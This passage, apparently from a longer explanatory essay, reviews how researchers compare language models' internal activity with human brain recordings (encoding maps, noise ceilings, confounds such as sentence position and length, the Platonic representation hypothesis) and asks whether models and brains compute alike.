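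Some methods miss important steps. Lindsey and colleagues' tracing doesn't explain how the model selects which earlier words to draw on, yet they found that a crucial step in finding the opposite of "small" worked by changing that selection. Finding information inside a model also doesn't show that the model uses it, so the better studies alter the model's internal activity and check the output.

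The findings are also biased towards the familiar, because researchers can most easily name features that match human ideas, such as Texas, rabbits or numbers ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues group whatever their features fail to capture into "error nodes", which they can't interpret. Nikankin and colleagues defined their rules of thumb by looking for patterns that people would recognise, and they could classify 91 per cent of the most important neurons. The remaining neurons showed no clear pattern, and may be doing nothing very interesting or following rules that nobody has thought to look for.

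## Whether language models and human brains work alike

Researchers can also compare a model's internal activity with a person's brain activity without first identifying what either one encodes. They give both the same words and check whether the model's activity predicts the brain's. It often does, and this is the most direct evidence that language models resemble us internally. But the prediction can succeed for uninteresting reasons, and even a genuine match may show only that the two systems represent the same things, not that they compute them in the same way.

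### How to score a model against a brain

The standard method has four steps:

1. Record people's brains while they read or listen. A functional MRI (fMRI) scanner measures blood flow in thousands of small cubes of tissue, or voxels. Electrodes on the brain's surface pick up electrical activity directly.
2. Give the same words to a language model and record its internal activity. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 1,600 numbers for each word at each layer.
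3. Fit a linear map. For each voxel or electrode, this means finding the weights that make the following prediction as accurate as possible: activity = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₆₀₀*x*₁₆₀₀, where the *x*'s are the model's numbers.
4. Use the same weights to predict the brain's response to new words, and correlate the predictions with the real recordings. A perfect match gives 1 and a useless map gives about 0.

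The fourth step is essential because a map with 1,600 weights can fit a few hundred recordings perfectly, even if they are noise. Details vary between studies. In *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026), seven people listened to autobiographical stories in a scanner. Blood flow responds slowly, so the map used the words from about two to eight seconds earlier. The researchers fitted it to nine stories and tested it on another.

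Brain recordings are so noisy that even a perfect model couldn't reach a correlation of 1. To estimate the best possible result, researchers predict one person's activity from other people's and extrapolate to an unlimited number of people. They divide the model's correlation by this estimate, called the "noise ceiling". If the ceiling is 0.32, a model with a correlation of 0.16 scores 50 per cent.

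### What a score of 100 per cent meant

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 models with three sets of recordings from the brain's language network. This network is a group of areas, mainly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that respond strongly to language and much less to other things. GPT-2 XL matched the recordings best overall.

| Recordings | Noise ceiling | GPT-2 XL's score | Correlation this implies |
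|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI, reading short passages | 0.32 | Close to 100% | About 0.32 |
| Electrodes, reading sentences | 0.17 | Close to 100% | About 0.17 |
| fMRI, listening to stories | 0.20 | 32% | About 0.06 |

A score near 100 per cent means that the model predicted a person's responses about as well as recordings of other people's brains could. A model can reach that score and still leave most of the variation in the recordings unexplained, since a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of it (0.32² ≈ 0.10).

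Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to match the brain better, with a correlation of 0.44. Skill at other language tasks, such as judging grammar, made no difference. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth suggest instead that learning to predict words may simply be a good way of discovering features of language that are useful for many purposes. A brain could use the same features without spending its time predicting.

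It was harder to explain why GPT-2 XL still scored about 51 per cent on average before any training, when its stored numbers were random. Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that the design of such models might already be somewhat brain-like.

In 2022, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues reported another influential comparison, using electrodes to measure brain activity. GPT-2 represents words with numbers that change with context, so "bank" gets different numbers beside "river" and beside "loan". GloVe, an older program, gives each word the same numbers everywhere. According to the summary in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), GPT-2's numbers predicted activity at more electrodes than GloVe's, but GloVe's also did well at many electrodes, including some in the classical language areas.

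### A hundred hours of everyday talk

A Turing test requires conversation, which is very different from reading sentences in a scanner. In 2025 Goldstein's group published a study of real conversations, *A unified acoustic-to-speech-to-language embedding space captures the neural basis*. Four patients with epilepsy already had electrodes on their brains for medical reasons, and the researchers recorded them day and night as they talked to family, friends and hospital staff. The recordings contained about 100 hours of speech and 520,209 words. The patients spoke a little under half of the words and heard the rest.

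The model was Whisper, which turns recorded speech into text. One part processes sound and another predicts words. The researchers took numbers from both parts for every word, fitted a map for each electrode, and tested it on conversations they had left out of the fitting. They repeated this at 161 time points, from two seconds before the start of each word to two seconds after.

The correlations reached 0.5 for the part that processes sound and about 0.25 for the part that predicts words. Both did better than traditional linguistic labels, such as lists of speech sounds and parts of speech. The sound part best matched areas for hearing and moving the mouth, while the word part best matched higher language areas. The timing also made sense. When patients spoke, the word part's match with Broca's area, a frontal language region, peaked about half a second before the word, and the sound part's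 match with the areas that control movement peaked about a fifth of a second before it. When patients listened, the matches peaked first in the hearing areas and about a fifth of a second later in Broca's area.

The map's success on new conversations is impressive because no two conversations were alike. The order of events is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism, since any speaker has to choose a word before pronouncing it and any listener has to hear a word before understanding it. The map might translate between two different codes for the same conversation, or brains and models might share principles of computation. Goldstein and colleagues consider both readings possible, but think the success of such a simple map gives some support to the second.

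### Position, length and the meanings of single words

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the three sets of recordings that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. In the original analysis, a test sentence often came from the same short passage as sentences used to fit the map. Brain signals change slowly, so two scans taken a few seconds apart look alike whatever the person is reading. To show how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a model that encoded only which scans came from the same passage and how close together they were. It predicted the passage recordings better than GPT-2 XL did, even though it had no information about the words.

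They then kept passages and stories whole, so that none was split between fitting and testing. GPT-2 XL's match with the story recordings fell to chance. For the passages, they measured how much of what GPT-2 XL predicted could also be predicted from simpler features, which they added one at a time. Reading had produced two sets of passage recordings:

| Features included | First experiment | Second experiment |
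|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39% | 61% |
| Plus a fixed set of numbers for each word | 81% | 90% |
| Plus which sense of the word applies | 86% | 93% |
| Plus sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

For the electrode recordings, a word's position in its sentence accounted for about 82 per cent of GPT-2 XL's match with brain activity. The untrained model's surprising success at predicting brain responses to the passages disappeared once the analysis included sentence length and position. This removes much of the reason to think the models' design is brain-like.

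The table shows two problems. If a model matches the brain because both keep track of how far through a passage they are, the match is trivial. The meanings of single words account for a large share of the match, and this share is not trivial, because a list of numbers that puts "soup" near "broth" captures something real about how people organise words. But programs much simpler than GPT-2 already had such lists, so this part of the match doesn't support the idea that a language model puts words together as we do.

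Yang and colleagues found much the same with better data, using scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Models matched the listeners' brain activity in all three languages, and in similar brain regions. But context-sensitive representations did not consistently match it better than fixed ones, and the choice of model layer made little difference.

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) set a much stricter standard. A model had to do better than controls such as random numbers and its own activity shifted in time, and also pass tests based on how brains resemble one another. No model result passed. The same tests did detect likeness between repeated recordings of people's brains in one of the datasets, so passing was possible. But few of the recordings were complete enough for every test, and Jia doesn't claim the result holds for all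 language models.

### What survives the stricter tests

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues accept in *From Language to Cognition* (2025) that random splits make the test too easy. When they held out whole topics, the trained models' raw scores for the passage recordings halved but remained well above zero. This answers the worry about neighbouring scans but doesn't fully answer the one about length and position, since a new topic still has first sentences and long sentences. The first worry also applies less to Goldstein's conversations, because the researchers divided them into continuous blocks. Feghhi and colleagues concede that complex features might matter more in studies with a lot of data from each person, which they didn't analyse.

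A flexible map might also pick out an obscure part of a model's activity that happens to track the brain. Lepori (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, tested this with high-resolution scans of eight people who listened to 200 sentences. The features that best explained their brain responses carried the most general information in the model. In some frontal areas, however, surprisal, a single number that measures how unexpected a word is, did fairly well without any of these features.

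A match between a language model and the brain is more convincing if it can guide an experiment. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which researchers used a GPT model to choose sentences that should strongly excite or suppress the brain's language network. The sentences had those effects in people whose brain data had not been used to fit the map between model and brain. Researchers have also trained models to lose their match with the brain while keeping their ability to predict text. According to *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), these models did worse on linguistic tasks than comparison models that kept the match, so whatever the models share with the brain seems to be useful for handling language.

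### Why bigger models don't match better

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested eight models from the Pythia family, each at 34 stages of training. The largest had 6.9 billion stored numbers, nearly 500 times as many as the smallest. The models' match with the brain's language network rose steeply, peaked after about 2 to 8 billion tokens of text, and then levelled off or declined, although training continued to 300 billion. Larger models didn't reliably match better once the researchers took the same number of artificial neurons from each. Otherwise, a larger model would have an unfair advantage, because it gives the map between model and brain more numbers to work with.

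The rise in the models' match with brain activity followed their command of grammar much more closely than their knowledge of the world or their reasoning, which kept improving after the rise ended. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports a similar pattern. A model began to match the left side of the brain better than the right when it learned to write well-formed prose, and this change had no such connection with its progress in mathematics.

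Language models' resemblance to the brain's language network levels off as they become more capable, because that network doesn't do most of our thinking. It responds little to arithmetic, and people with damage confined to it can lose much of their language and still do sums and reason. We wouldn't expect a model's progress in mathematics to make it more like this network. One finding, however, suggests that models do become less human-like as they improve. Early in training, the words that a model predicted poorly were also the ones that people read slowly, but this link weakened as the models became better than people at predicting text.

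### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues suggested a general reason for capable networks to become alike. Photographs and sentences both reflect the same world, so networks that learn from either might come to represent it in the same way. The researchers called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the reasoning to people, arguing that if brains also model that world, whatever makes networks more like each other should also make them more like brains.

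To test the original hypothesis, researchers give a set of pictures to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model. One measure is based on which items each model places close together. For example, if the vision model puts a photograph of a ferry close to photographs of a harbour and a canoe, researchers check whether the language model puts their captions close together too. Other measures compare the whole arrangement, including how far the ferry is from a volcano or a wedding cake.

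Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the whole-arrangement measures are biased. Models that use more numbers to represent each item look more alike by chance. So do models with more layers, because researchers report the best match among all pairs of layers. Gröger and colleagues corrected for these biases by giving pictures the wrong captions and measuring the similarity that remained. When they applied the correction to 204 pairs of models and 1,024 pictures, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common whole-arrangement measure, but stayed near 0.85 on the neighbour measure. They therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks come to represent the same things as neighbours, but not at the same distances.

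Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction can remove the trend when researchers apply it to the best match among layers, so wider convergence remains possible. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) raises the more basic problem that "the same representation" has no fixed meaning. Almost any two networks count as the same if any linear map between them is allowed and each has more numbers per item than there are items, but hardly any do if every distance between items must match.

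*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to the hypothesis's inference that models with similar representations all capture a single underlying reality. Models could instead be converging on a human view of the world, since people wrote the captions and chose what to photograph. This would still make the models more like us. But the levelling-off in the Pythia models counts against the simplest way of extending the hypothesis to brains, under which greater scale and more training should keep improving the match.

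### Similar representations, different steps

Activity in a language model and a human brain may match because both respond to the same words, even if they work differently. Similarly, the reading on an alcohol Celsius thermometer predicts the reading on a digital Fahrenheit thermometer through the linear map F = 1.8C + 32. One uses the expansion of a liquid and the other an electronic sensor, but both respond to the temperature. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) explains that a successful map shows that a model contains the relevant information in an accessible form, but not which of its components carry it.

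Brains and models agree about far more than one number, which makes it less likely that they have nothing else in common. But to show that they follow the same steps, researchers would have to match the stages between input and output. The two people who multiplied 13 by 24, for instance, started and finished with the same numbers but used different steps to get the answer.

Studies have looked for such stages by testing whether a model's successive layers match successive areas of the brain. Several found that they do, but Yang and colleagues found little sign of a match. Their scanner took a picture every two seconds, during which a listener hears several words, so it could easily have missed the steps by which a brain interprets each word. Electrodes are fast enough to record these steps, but they cover only part of the brain.

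A language model and a human brain can form similar representations without learning in similar ways. The Pythia models needed at least 2 billion tokens of training text to reach their best match with human brains, and a person hearing 20,000 words a day would need roughly 200 years to hear that much. Other researchers have reported a good match after an amount of training closer to a child's experience, so the gap may be smaller. Even so, a model learns a word like "soup" only from other words, without the bowl on the table that a child can see.

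A match between a model's activity and a brain's is even weaker evidence about feelings. When you read "my tooth hurts", your language network represents the sentence even though your tooth is fine. If a model's activity predicts that network's response, the model and the network share something that doesn't involve pain even in you.

### Human-like in one part, alien in another

A language model may be human-like in some respects and alien in others. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) gives a reason to consider language and reasoning separately, because people use different brain systems for language and for much of their reasoning. Models seem to have some specialisation too. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues adapted the test neuroscientists use to find a person's language areas and ran it on 18 models. They found units that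 responded selectively to language, and switching these off damaged the models' language much more than switching off random units did. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) reports that, in models with separate expert parts for different kinds of thinking, each part best matches the corresponding brain system.

The evidence that language models and human brains work alike is strongest for word meanings and sentence structure, and most of it comes from models much smaller than today's chatbots. Even if they are alike in these respects, models can still use strange methods for other tasks, as Claude does when it adds 36 and 59. If a model in a Turing test says, "She'd be 95 now, my gran," it might represent "gran" in much the same relation to other words as the judge's brain does, but have calculated 95 by steps very different from those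 taught in school.
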